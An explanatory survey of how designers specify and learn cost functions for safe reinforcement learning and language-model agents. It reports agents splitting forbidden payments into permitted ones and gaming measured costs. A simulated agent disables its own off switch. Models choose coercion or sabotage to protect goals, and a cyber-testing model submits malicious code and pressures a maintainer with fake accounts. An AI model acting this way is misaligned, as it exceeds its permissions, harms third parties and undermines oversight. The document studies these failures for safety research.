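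A penalty on variance also lowers the dose in this model, because results vary more at higher doses. Richens and colleagues then altered the model so that results varied widely among untreated patients and the drug made them more consistent. In that version the penalty, however small, favoured a dose that was both less effective and more harmful than the one with the best average effect. A designer who saw only the first result might take it as evidence that the penalty works.

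Their remedy needs a causal model and a baseline, and Beckers and colleagues dispute both the baseline and the test of causation. An upper bound on harm can still be calculated from outcome data without a causal model, but the bound is 20% for both treatments, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

### Harm in a sequence of harmless steps

Suppose a company lets a software agent pay a supplier up to 1,000 dollars a day without approval, and the designer assigns a cost of 1 to any single payment above that amount. This discourages a payment of 4,500 dollars, but five payments of 900 dollars on the same day have a cost of 0. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar behavior in experiments with agents built on language models. In several instances, the agents split a prohibited transfer into several permitted actions to do what the user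 wanted, without being told to evade the rule.

Repeating a correct action can also cause harm, as when an agent pays the same invoice twice. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports a finding by Li about "writes", which are instructions that change stored data, such as an order to pay. Frontier agents repeated the write in 56–74% of episodes when the outcome of the first attempt was still unknown or the system had delivered the request twice.

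The standard remedy is to add memory to the state. If $x_t$ is the size of a payment and $m_t$ is the total already sent to that supplier today, the designer can write

$$m_{t+1}=m_t+x_t,\qquad c=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m_t+x_t>1000,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The cost function now assigns a cost of 1 to the second payment of 900 dollars. Because $m_t$ is part of the state, the cost again depends only on the current state and action, so ordinary training methods apply. The remaining budget $\eta_t$, which turned a limit on the total into a limit on each step, is the same kind of memory.

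When the stage a task has reached matters more than a running total, designers can use a *reward machine*, which moves between a few internal states as events occur and gives different rewards in each. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes these machines as a recent way to express goals that step-by-step rewards can't. An invoice might be "unpaid", "pending" or "paid", and an order to pay it would have a cost of 0 in the first state and 1 in the other two. Software engineers often store the memory in the receiving system instead. They attach a unique label, called an *idempotency key*, to each request so that the system can recognise and ignore repeats. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do*, these keys cut repeated writes from 28% to 4% in one comparison.

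Memory helps only if the designer knows which part of the past matters. For example, tracking the total paid to each supplier won't reveal that an agent has split a payment between two suppliers with the same owner. Remembering everything is rarely practical, since just 20 yes-or-no facts about the past multiply the number of states by about a million.

The agent also needs access to the memory. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) trained agents on safety rules that concern a whole run. They used a neural network, trained on labelled runs, to condense the run so far into a short list of numbers. A policy that received only the present state could not fully comply with the rules. When two histories lead to the same state, such a policy cannot treat them differently, even if an action is safe after one and unsafe after the other.

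### Several goals in one reward

Many training methods accept only a single reward, so designers are tempted to combine every goal into that reward. The hospital, for example, might compare three policies for its robot. It wants as many deliveries as possible with at most 0.1 contacts with people per run.

| | Contacts per run | Deliveries per run |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 20 |
| Careful | 0.1 | 10 |
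| Parked | 0 | 0 |

The hospital ranks the careful policy first, the parked one second and the fast one last. No weighted sum of contacts and deliveries can produce that ranking, because the careful policy is exactly halfway between the other two on both measures. Its weighted sum is therefore always halfway between theirs, so it can at best tie for first, like the taxi's mixture of driving styles.

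A cleverer reward would not do better. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if any single step-by-step reward ranks all policies in the same way as a combination of several goals, then some weighted sum of those goals does too. No single step-by-step reward can therefore express a threshold like the hospital's, a strict ranking of goals, or the aim of doing as well as possible on whichever goal is doing worst. The exceptions are trivial, such as a threshold that every policy meets.

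They prove a similar result about risk. A designer might want the tenth near miss in a day to count for more than the first, or want each extra unit of reward to matter less than the one before. Both require a nonlinear function of the old total. A new step-by-step reward can rescale that total or shift it by a constant, but it can't make it nonlinear, again because it keeps no record of what has happened so far. The proof requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 and considers every conceivable run, including those that a particular environment would make impossible.

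The results depend on what it means for a reward to express a goal. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly. If the designer only needs one particular policy to rank highest, some reward will always achieve this, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They prefer the stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the order of the imperfect ones matters.

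Abel and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), considered a test in between, in which the designer sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Even this can be impossible. Suppose a robot goes through two corridors on every run, and staff don't mind which side it keeps to as long as it is the same side in both. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the rewards in the two corridors, with any discounting already included, and let $L$ and $R$ stand for left and right. Then

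$$\big[r_1(L)+r_2(L)\big]+\big[r_1(R)+r_2(R)\big]=\big[r_1(L)+r_2(R)\big]+\big[r_1(R)+r_2(L)\big].$$

The two acceptable policies have the same total score as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. The problem disappears if the robot remembers which side it chose in the first corridor.

Bowling and colleagues showed in 2023 that a step-by-step reward can represent someone's preferences between policies if and only if those preferences obey the four classic axioms of expected utility and a fifth axiom about time. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates this result.

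*Independence*, one of the classic axioms, requires that if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it after mixing both with the same third option. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) explains that a constraint on an average can break this axiom, because mixing in a safe option can make a forbidden strategy permissible. In the invented taxi example, the company prefers careful driving to aggressive driving because aggressive driving exceeds its limit on collisions. But if the taxi drives carefully three days in four and the company chooses only how it drives on the fourth, choosing aggressive driving meets the limit and earns more, so the company's preference reverses.

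Designers can avoid the problem by keeping the goals separate, as constrained reinforcement learning does, and using an algorithm built for the kind of combination they want. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms for thresholds, strict rankings and risk aversion. However, no single method covers everything. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of writing down an objective. They found that the most expressive ones are probably impractical to optimise in general, while several of the practical ones can each express a task that the others can't.

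Another approach replaces the numbers with reasons. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a simulated delivery robot that crosses a narrow bridge. The robot has a duty to attempt a rescue when someone is in the water, and a duty not to push anyone off the bridge. It learns these duties, and which takes priority, from a judge who corrects it case by case. Dargasz discusses the approach's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem. If the robot ranked rescue above not pushing, regardless of probability, it would knock one person into the water for a slim chance of saving another.

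Skalse and Abate identify another troublesome kind of goal, which concerns what the agent *could* do. "Always be able to return to your charging dock" requires the robot to avoid places from which it could not return, even if it never actually goes back. In a known building, a designer can list the rooms whose doors lock behind the robot and penalise entering them, but a new building would need a new list. Skalse and Abate prove that for any one known environment some ordinary reward works, but that no single reward works in all of them.

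### Damage that nobody listed

A penalty for *side effects* is an attempt to do without such lists. The designer states the task, and a general formula discourages the agent from changing anything else too much. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a reward of

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. An agent crossing a room should then walk around a vase, because breaking it would save only a few steps. An agent making an omelette should still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

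The obvious deviation measure is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. But once it has done one thing it can't undo, this penalty is already at its maximum, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use *relative reachability*, which averages over all possible states:

$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';z)-R(s;z),\,0\big).$$

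Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states, and $R(s;z)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $z$. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. If pushing a box into a corner puts 40 of 100 states out of reach, the penalty is 0.4. If pushing it sideways puts 10 out of reach, the penalty is 0.1. In a similar test, agents with relative reachability took the longer route that kept the box out of the corner, while agents with the simpler measure did not.

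*Attainable utility* measures the change in the rewards that the agent could earn on a range of other tasks:

$$d_{AU}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}\big|V_r(s')-V_r(s)\big|,$$

where $\mathcal R$ is a set of reward functions and $V_r(s)$ is the most the agent could earn from state $s$ under reward $r$. As *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) points out, this penalises gains in ability as well as losses. The difference showed in a test where an agent could disable its own off switch. With a baseline of inaction, versions that penalised only losses disabled the switch, and versions that penalised any change left it alone. However, penalising gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

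As with harm to a person, much depends on the baseline, and each of the three usual choices can misfire.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | How it misfires |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to be smashed |
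| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | An agent driving a car pays nothing for spilling coffee in it |

The sushi and vase failures occurred in simulations. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a penalty measured from the starting state gave the agent a reason to prevent it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation, and by breaking it the agent brought the world back into line with the baseline. Comparing one step at a time removed both failures. (To catch delayed effects, such as putting a vase on a belt that will later drop it, the program also has to simulate what would happen next with and without the action.)

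Krakovna and colleagues raise the coffee as a hypothetical case against their own method. A driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes, so compared with doing nothing, spilling the coffee adds no damage. A baseline of following the road would fix this, but they say such a baseline is hard to define for every task at once. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent against one that always hands the decision to a human. Kosoy's comparison concerns overall performance, but as a baseline for side effects it would penalize the agent for spilling the coffee, since a human driver would have kept to the road. The program would then need a model of what the human would have done.

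These penalties are also far from practical use in their exact form. Krakovna and colleagues tested them in tiny grid worlds, using a perfect simulator to predict the effects of inaction. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which means a million pairs in a world with only 1,000 states.

The simplest version of the reachability penalty ignores some harms, such as a painful bruise that heals, because they put no state permanently out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. But then someone has to say what matters, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

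### Lower cost without less harm

Training makes gaps in a cost function worse, because it searches for policies with a high reward and a low measured cost, whether or not they reduce the harm. Suppose the hospital robot records contacts through a sensor on its front bumper. Slowing down near people would prevent a collision but lose five points of reward. Turning slightly, so that the robot's side hits them instead, would lose only one point, and the sensor would not record the collision. A robot trained on that record would learn to turn. Before training, the robot had no particular tendency to hit people with its side, so the sensor may have been a good guide to how many people it hit.

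*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) studies a simulated cleaning task in which an agent can raise its measured score without cleaning more, either by covering dirt or by picking it up and never delivering it. The researchers added a cost of 1 for each step on which the agent covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt at the end. The agent also learned from demonstrations, but in an earlier version of the method, new experience overwrote them in storage, and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of an agent without the cost. Penalising the two known tricks was apparently not enough to make the agent clean.

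Ordinary training for a task can also teach an agent to break rules that get in its way. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), software agents used a programming interface with a usage cap. In a matching set of cases, they had permission to exceed the cap. Each percentage in the table comes from 48 attempts.

| | Before training | After task training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a violation, under the cap | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
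| Attempts with a profitable violation, under the cap | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Score for useful work, under the cap | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Use of the larger allowance, with permission | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

Task training nearly tripled the violations, and safety training brought them well below their original level, though four of the 48 attempts still contained one. The agents with safety training still used the larger allowance in almost every case where they had permission, so they had not simply become more cautious overall. But their useful work under the cap was hardly better than before any training, which suggests that much of the gain from task training had come from breaking the rule.

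An agent's average reward can rise while it gets worse at the most dangerous cases. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a medical language model on simulated patients. The agent could ask for findings one at a time, with a small penalty for each, before it chose an action. When only the final result counted, training often raised the average reward by teaching the agent to ask fewer questions. In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, the best procedure was to gather four findings before ordering emergency treatment, but the trained agent chose its action after one. Even an agent that had first learned to gather evidence carefully came to ask fewer questions during this training, and it did worse on high-risk cases as its average reward rose.

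Giving the agent extra credit for questions that reduced uncertainty improved its results in diagnosis. In a separate drug-dosing task, the agent asked too few questions when this credit was too small and too many when it was too large. These findings point to a possible problem but don't reliably measure its size, because the test set for diagnosis contained only two high-risk patients.

The clinical agent asked too little, but this broke no safety rule. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes more generally that an agent can satisfy all its safety constraints and still exploit a badly chosen reward. A designer who separates cost from reward therefore still has to check the reward.

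### What more effort can fix

A cost function can capture harm that depends on history if the state includes enough memory, because any rule about the past then becomes a step-by-step rule. The only obstacles are working out what to remember and handling the extra states.

A richer state also weakens the results about single rewards. The robot in the corridors needs to remember only one fact. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* notes that weights which depend on context can go into the state, so safety can matter more at night or near children. But no memory of today's run can express the taxi's limit on average collisions, because the average also covers all the other ways the day might have gone. This limits what a single reward can express in principle, but it matters little to a designer in practice, since the constrained problem keeps the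 limit separate.

The loss of information about causes is harder to fix, because collecting more outcome data doesn't help. Measuring a new variable may. For example, if a blood test reveals the allergy to treatment 2, the result becomes part of the context, and an agent that only maximises survival will stop giving treatment 2 to allergic patients.

In the investment example, a designer could write the harm of a larger stake as an ordinary cost. When the market turns Alice's return into a loss, multiplying the stake by $K$ adds $K-1$ times that loss, and the assistant can observe both $K$ and the loss. But the formula is correct only if the market would have moved the same way without the assistant, so it would be wrong if the assistant's trades became large enough to move prices. That causal knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the record of outcomes.

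Unlisted damage and gaming are harder to classify. With effort, designers can deal with each side effect or trick once somebody has found it, but they can't show that none remain. This matters less when the agent's job is narrower. Krakovna and colleagues accept that explicit penalties can be enough for agents that work in a narrow set of environments. A baseline like "follow the road" is easy to write for an agent that only drives.

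A cost function doesn't have to be the only safeguard. If the hospital robot's motors can't move it fast enough to break a bone, a mistake in its cost function may lead to bruises or late deliveries, which staff can report and have corrected in the formula. With that limit on speed, a cost function that would be reckless to rely on alone may be good enough.

Even Alice's assistant improves a great deal under one crude rule, that it may not increase her stake, so $K$ can't exceed 1. The assistant that maximises expected return then makes the 10-dollar trade instead of gambling, and so does the risk-averse assistant if $\beta$ is below 0.003. At higher values of $\beta$, the risk-averse assistant still cancels her investment. A second rule, that it must ask Alice first, would prevent most of the remaining problems.

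## Learning the cost from people

A nurse who watches a delivery robot may be able to pick out the unsafe runs but not write a formula for $c(s,a)$. A *learned cost model* is a cost function that a program estimates from such judgements. People can supply these judgements in four forms.

| What people supply | What the program fits | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of careful behaviour | The constraint that best explains why the demonstrators gave up reward | A score for how permissible each action is |
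| A safe-or-unsafe label for each run | A network that predicts the label | A probability of being safe for each step |
| A rule in ordinary words | Very little, since existing language models compare the rule with a description of the situation | A cost of 0 or 1 for each step |
| Comparisons between two outputs | A network that predicts which one people will find more harmful | A cost for each output |

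### Demonstrations

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* starts from recordings of experts doing a task safely. The program knows the reward, so it can tell where the experts could have earned more, and it attributes the difference to a constraint. A common version assumes that experts produce a run $\tau$ with probability

$$P(\tau)=\frac1Z\,e^{\beta r(\tau)}\prod_t \varphi(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the run's total reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly the experts favour reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The score $\varphi$ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one. The program adjusts $\varphi$ to make the recorded runs as probable as possible. Low and Kumar point out that this score depends only on the current state and action, so it misses harms that depend on history.

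An invented example shows why demonstrations leave much about the cost undetermined. Four routes lead from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward, taking 25, 30, 40 and 60 seconds. Nurses steer a robot along the 40-second route in all 20 demonstrations. The figures below assume that $e^{\beta r} = e^{-\text{seconds}/10}$.

| Routes the constraint forbids | Chance that one demonstration takes the 40-second route | Chance that all 20 do |
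|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | Almost zero |
| 25 and 30 seconds | 88% | 8% |
| 25, 30 and 60 seconds | 100% | 100% |

The nurses clearly had some reason to avoid the two faster routes. But the best fit also forbids the 60-second route, which they may have avoided only because it is slow. At the extreme, this kind of fitting forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do. Designers can add a preference for forbidding as little as possible, but the demonstrations don't determine how strong it should be.

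The recordings also don't show what was wrong with the faster routes. Those routes might pass sleeping patients, cross a wet floor or block the emergency entrance, and all three explanations fit the same 20 runs. Once the floor dries or the robot moves to another building, its behaviour will depend on which explanation it learned. Demonstrations under more varied conditions would rule some of them out. The program also assumes that the reward covers everything else the experts care about. If the nurses took the 40-second route because it passes the coffee machine, the program would wrongly treat the faster routes as unsafe.

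Demonstrations can also be hard to collect. Low and Kumar note that experts may struggle to show safe behaviour on a machine with complex and unfamiliar dynamics, and that recognising an unsafe pattern in a recording is easier.

### Labels on whole runs

Low and Kumar therefore trained a cost model on recorded runs with a single label each, "safe" or "unsafe". The model gives each step a probability $p_t$ of being safe, based on the state, the action and a summary of the run so far. It then multiplies these probabilities together:

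$$P(\text{run is safe})=\prod_t p_t,\qquad \log P(\text{run is safe})=\sum_t\log p_t .$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each step gets its own penalty, $-\log p_t$, which a training method can treat much like an ordinary cost.

Suppose a run labelled unsafe has three steps. If their probabilities of being safe are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.05, the product is about 0.05, and the last step is responsible for nearly all of the risk. If each probability is 0.37, the product is about the same, but the steps are equally responsible. We can't distinguish these cases from one label, but we can with labels from other runs. If the first two steps also appear in many safe runs, their probabilities must be close to 1. Low and Kumar also labelled shorter segments within the runs, which helps to locate the unsafe steps.

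Their method assumes that a run is safe only if every segment of it is safe. This works for one of their test rules, which forbids an agent from spending more than 15% of any 20 steps outside a zone, but not for a rule that lets the agent correct a mistake, for example by going back to close a door it left open.

For each task, the researchers recorded about 400,000 runs from an agent learning without any constraint. The cost model then classified runs with 97–99% accuracy. The researchers set a target of 90% safe runs, judged by the true rule, which neither the cost model nor the agent had access to. Agents trained with the cost model reached the target and still earned good rewards, while unconstrained agents earned more but broke the rules.

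Success depended on how the program adjusted the penalty for unsafe behaviour. A version that required the average probability of a safe run to be at least 0.9 missed the target on every main task. The successful version required the average logarithm of that probability to be at least $\log 0.9\approx-0.105$, which is stricter. For example, if nine runs in ten are certain to be safe and the tenth has a 0.0001 probability of being safe, the average probability is 0.9, which passes, but the average logarithm is −0.92, which fails.

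The labels came from a script that applied the rule perfectly. People would be slower and less consistent. At 30 seconds a run, labelling 400,000 runs would take more than 3,300 hours. High accuracy can also mislead when violations are rare. Suppose 10 runs in 1,000 are unsafe, and a model misjudges 2% of safe runs and 2% of unsafe ones. It will flag about 10 unsafe runs and 20 safe ones, so two alarms in three are false. The recordings also have to contain violations, which harm no one in a simulator but could harm patients in a hospital.

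### Rules in ordinary words

Hospital staff could write down a rule instead of providing labels. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns such a rule into a cost in four steps.

1. The language model GPT-3.5 condenses the rule and removes ambiguity.
2. A program uses fixed templates to describe what the agent observes and does.
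3. A smaller language model converts the rule and the description into lists of numbers, $h_c$ and $h_o$. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. The program compares the two lists and sets the cost:

$$\hat c=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \cos(h_c,h_o)>T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. $T$ is the threshold for predicting a violation.

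In a simple grid world with lava, water and grass, this procedure caught 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. Before the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on pairs of rules, it caught only 86.6% of violations.

On some tasks, agents trained on predicted costs broke the true rule less often than agents trained on true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that the program predicting the costs had counted risky but permitted moves as violations, so the agents learned to avoid those as well.

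Lou and colleagues set $T$ to 0.4 in the grid world and 0.55 in a robot navigation task. These thresholds aren't directly comparable because the descriptions in the two tasks differ, and the paper doesn't report results for different thresholds in the same task. Within a single task, though, a lower threshold can count more situations as violations. Suppose the rule is to avoid lava, and the similarity is 0.7 when the agent stands in lava, 0.5 when it stands next to lava and 0.2 when it stands on grass. With a threshold of 0.55, only standing in lava counts as a violation. With a threshold of 0.4, standing next to lava does too, so the rule also forbids the agent from approaching it.

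A designer who could convert similarity into a probability of violation could set the alarm threshold according to how bad each kind of error is. If missing a violation is $k$ times as bad as a false alarm, the program should raise an alarm whenever the probability exceeds $1/(1+k)$, which is 10% for $k=9$.

However, a sentence can score as similar to a rule without describing a violation of it. "The robot is leaving the lava" may score close to "do not enter the lava" because both concern robots and lava. The templates also limit what the program can detect. If they never mention fire exits, a rule about keeping fire exits clear can't produce an alarm, so the designer still has to list what the program should notice.

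The wording of the rule also matters. Without the step that condenses it, agents on one layout broke the rule 6.8 times per episode instead of 3.2. When asked directly whether the agent had broken the rule, GPT-3.5 did badly, and GPT-4 did better but still worse than the four-step procedure. Both models are now several generations old, so a current one might do well enough to make the other steps unnecessary.

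### Comparisons, and a limit on the learned cost

Most people would struggle to rate how harmful a chatbot's reply is with a number, but they can often pick the more harmful of two replies. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains language models on comparisons like this. If annotators (the people who make the comparisons) only choose the better reply, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, annotators choose the more helpful reply and, separately, the more harmful one. The method then fits a reward model $r$ to the helpfulness choices and a cost model $C$ to the harm choices.

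Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build on this method. They train the cost model to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y^+)-C(x,y^-)\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the user's prompt, $y^+$ is the reply that annotators judged more harmful, and $y^-$ is the other reply. A difference in cost of 2 means an 88% chance that an annotator will call $y^+$ more harmful. Safe RLHF then trains the language model $\pi$ to solve

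$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[C(x,y)]\le 0,\quad \mathbb E\big[D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\le\epsilon .$$

The last condition keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because optimizing too hard for a learned score tends to make replies worse.

The loss depends only on differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would leave it unchanged. Safe RLHF therefore has extra terms that raise the costs of harmful replies and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so their loss doesn't determine where zero lies, although their safety limit is zero. The costs can also be negative, unlike the hospital robot's, so nine very harmless replies with a cost of −1 each can offset one dangerous reply with a cost of 9.

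The method that Chittepu and colleagues add is a test that a trained model must pass before anyone uses it. They set aside some prompts, train the model on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, and then calculate its costs on the prompts they set aside. The model passes if

$$\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}\ \le\ \tau,$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost, $s$ is the standard deviation, $n$ is the number of test prompts, $\tau$ is the limit and $t$ is a factor that depends on the required confidence. If the model fails, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. With the confidence set at 90%, the chance of returning a model whose true average cost is above the limit is at most 10%.

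More test prompts make it easier for a safe model to pass. Suppose the average cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 5 and the limit is zero. The left-hand side is about 0.45 with 100 prompts, so the model fails, but it falls to about −0.10 with 4,000 prompts, so the model passes.

In 30 trials at 90% confidence, the new method never returned an unsafe model. This is consistent with the guarantee but is a weak test of it, because a true failure rate as high as about 9.5% could plausibly produce no failures in 30 trials. The researchers also tried five limits from 0 down to −12, once each. The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' replies to 100 new prompts and judged the new method's less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29.

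The guarantee covers the average *learned* cost. If the cost model gives some kind of harmful reply too low a cost, a language model can pass the test while giving that reply often. The proof also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

A cost model can be unreliable in situations unlike the ones people compared. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe a similar problem in *Teaching Claude Why* with a *preference model*, which scores replies much as a reward model does. They wanted examples of agents behaving well under pressure. Selecting examples by the preference model's score gave worse results than having a language model check whether the agent had misbehaved. The researchers believe the preference model was poorly calibrated for such situations.

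### Severity and disagreement

The gap between two learned costs reflects how consistently annotators judge one output to be worse than the other, not how much worse they think it is. If 99% of annotators say that a broken hip is worse than a bruise, and 99% say that a large bruise is worse than a small one, the loss gives both pairs the same gap, $\ln(99)\approx4.6$. An agent trained on these costs would try equally hard to avoid either increase in harm.

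In some datasets, annotators therefore also grade severity, for instance as minor, moderate or severe. These levels separate very different harms but only rank them, so the designer still has to give each level a number, as the hospital did for brushes, knocks and fractures.

If annotators split evenly over which of two replies is more harmful, the cost model learns the same cost for both. Equal costs are reasonable if everyone found the choice difficult. But if half the annotators are nurses who are sure that a reply about drug doses is harmless, and the other half are parents who are sure that it is dangerous, the learned cost matches neither group's opinion. A designer who keeps each annotator's answers can fit a separate cost model for each group and decide openly whose judgement to follow, or apply the more cautious one.

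Replacing the annotators with several language models doesn't remove the disagreement, as the AgentDoG researchers found when four models labelled the same runs.

### Eighteen harms on one scale

A single language model's choices can at least be consistent with each other. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) used one model's choices to put 18 harms on a single scale. The harms fall into six categories, each with low, intermediate and high tiers.

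| Category | Example from the low tier | Example from the high tier |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking information | Sending an internal meeting schedule to an outsider | Sending an outsider a company's AI model |
| Deception | Falsely reporting a ten-minute fault in a minor service | Issuing a false evacuation order for an occupied building |
| Identity abuse | Sending a routine message in a colleague's name | Posing as a safety official to send people into an unsafe building |
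| Sabotage | Interrupting a test service for ten minutes | Disabling a hospital's patient monitors for an hour |
| Coercion | Threatening to reveal a minor embarrassing mistake | Threatening to release records that would probably end a career |
| Withholding help | Delaying non-urgent help by ten minutes | Cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die |

The tiers rank harms only within a category. Sending out a company's AI model and leaving someone to die are both in the high tier, though few people would call them equally bad. A single scale across categories can separate them. Jaipersaud and Creager added to such a scale four reference outcomes, ranging from a ten-minute wait to the deaths of 100 people.

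They showed the harms and outcomes in pairs to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model, and asked which was more severe. They asked about each pair in five wordings and in both orders, since the order can affect a model's answer. They then gave every harm a position $v$ on the scale, so that the probability of choosing harm $i$ over harm $j$ was close to $\sigma(v_i-v_j)$. Safe RLHF uses the same formula for costs.

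The scale agreed with the model's own choice for 98% of pairs, so the choices contained almost no circles like the one in Norcross's puzzle about headaches and deaths. But this figure measures only consistency, and a model that consistently ranked embarrassment as worse than death would score just as well. Jaipersaud and Creager report that the order "broadly tracks the intended stakes", from short delays to life-threatening injury and 100 deaths, but they give no figure for how often it matched the intended tiers.

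A designer could use a scale like this as a first draft of severity weights and have people correct it. Its distances have the same weakness as other learned costs, because they reflect how reliably the model chose one harm over another. They also come from a single, fairly old model.

### From judging a harm to avoiding it

Jaipersaud and Creager then tested whether the model's ranking of harms predicted what it would do. They paired each of the 18 harms with 14 goals, such as finishing a report on time or preventing 100 deaths. In every pair, the model could protect the goal only by causing the harm. They fitted the formula

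$$D\approx\alpha+\beta_G G-\beta_H H,$$

where $D$ measures how strongly the model favours the harmful option, $G$ is how important it rates the goal and $H$ is how severe it rates the harm. The formula explained 56% of the variation in cases that the researchers had held back. Severity alone explained 30%.

A higher severity rating therefore made the model less likely to choose the harmful option, but a more important goal could offset this effect. The formula sets no limit on harm that the goal can't override.

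The way the model had to respond also mattered. The researchers wrote 94 of the conflicts as short fictional scenarios and presented the same facts in three ways.

| How the model had to respond | Probability or rate of the harmful option |
|---|---|
| Choose between two labelled options | 37.5% |
| Describe its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Call a software tool | 73.8% |

A cost model or safety test that relied on multiple-choice answers would have greatly underestimated how often this model took harmful actions through tools. In a longer test, where the model had to find the facts in a mailbox, the rate fell to 2.8%. This wasn't mainly restraint, because 84% of those runs ended without either the harmful action or a refusal. (A second language model sorted the runs into these groups, and when one of the researchers checked 30 of them, the two agreed on 25.)

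A more serious case involved a much more capable model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the model's cyber skills by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code (AISI, 2026). AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

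In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. During the task, it often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

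The direct answers show that the model could often recognise the harm, but this ability helped little during the task, perhaps because the model had already concluded that nobody real was involved. An agent that decides for itself who is real can reduce the cost of harming people to zero without changing the cost function. A designer can reduce this danger by having a separate program judge each action, using facts that the agent can't alter. That program should not simply accept the agent's explanation, since Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

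Training can also make an agent act more in line with its judgement. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, in fictional situations that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They compared several sets of training examples. The table gives their sizes in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
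|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the model behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the model also explains its values (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| More of the cases with explanations (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
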